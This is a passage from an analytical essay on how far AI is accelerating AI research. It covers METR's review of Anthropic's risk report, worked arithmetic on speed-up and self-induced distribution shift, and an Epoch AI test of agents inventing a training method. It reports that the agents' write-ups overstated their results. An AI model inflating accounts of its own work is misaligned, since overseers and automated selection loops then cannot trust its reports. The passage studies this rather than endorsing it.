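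METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain. Taken literally, this means Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate without AI's contribution. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, AI would add only about 0.3 times the old rate.

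Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful for estimating how much each kind of change contributes.

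Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in August, but wrote in its private report that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

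The acceleration may be only weak evidence against the view that self-induced shift strongly slows self-improvement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. The argument about self-induced shift applies least to these tasks, because a gain on fixed questions remains after the AI adopts the modification.

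Suppose a 1.9-fold acceleration raises a company's benchmark gain from 10 points a year to 19. Suppose also that the shift term grows from −1 point to −6 because people rely on each new model more heavily, and that benchmark gains otherwise carry over fully to use. The gain in use then rises from 9 points a year to 13, a 44% increase, while the benchmark shows a 90% increase. These numbers are invented, and the shift term could equally be positive.

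The way Anthropic achieved the acceleration is more revealing. If effective compute is to grow twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to make up the whole difference. Let training compute contribute $c$ to the old growth rate and better methods contribute $m$. The new rate for methods must then be $k$ times the old one, where

$$c + km = 2(c+m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2 + \frac{c}{m}.$$

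$k$ is 3 if methods used to supply half the growth, and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gets the same range, but widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused. In her model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She suggests that this figure may be about 10 today, because easier discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up.

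That calculation is rough and depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Staff impressions point in a similar direction. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic of about a 12-fold benefit. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic thinks was somewhat too high.

Coding agents that write software and run experiments for hours provide much of this help. Better agents and longer runs are both exposed changes, and Anthropic uses them in its own codebase, where each version affects what the next one works on. If such changes usually needed long waits or often made things worse, a doubling of the rate of progress would be hard to explain. This is evidence against the idea that self-induced distribution shift stops exposed changes from being useful. It doesn't rule out a smaller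 slowdown, or damage that appears only on tasks that are hard to grade.

### Inventing a new training method

METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting it might soon be able to.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of one such contribution. The test measures whether an AI system can invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers that it has never seen. The first comparison was with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

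In Owen's report, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents had used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Their write-ups also overstated their results, so a loop that accepted changes based on such write-ups would choose poorly even without distribution shift. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method, even though they had the advantage of already knowing about it.

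One method is a small sample, and an agent that fails to match one invention might still find others. But the result fits METR's account of AI as a powerful assistant to researchers who still supply many of the important ideas. For now, AI probably contributes more through engineering, tuning and faster experiments than through inventions on the scale of the transformer.

If agents do learn to invent such methods, the results won't all be score-preserving. SDPO trains a model on its own attempts, so it is one of the exposed changes. A short trial could miss any damage, as it would have in the reinforcement learning runs that later collapsed.
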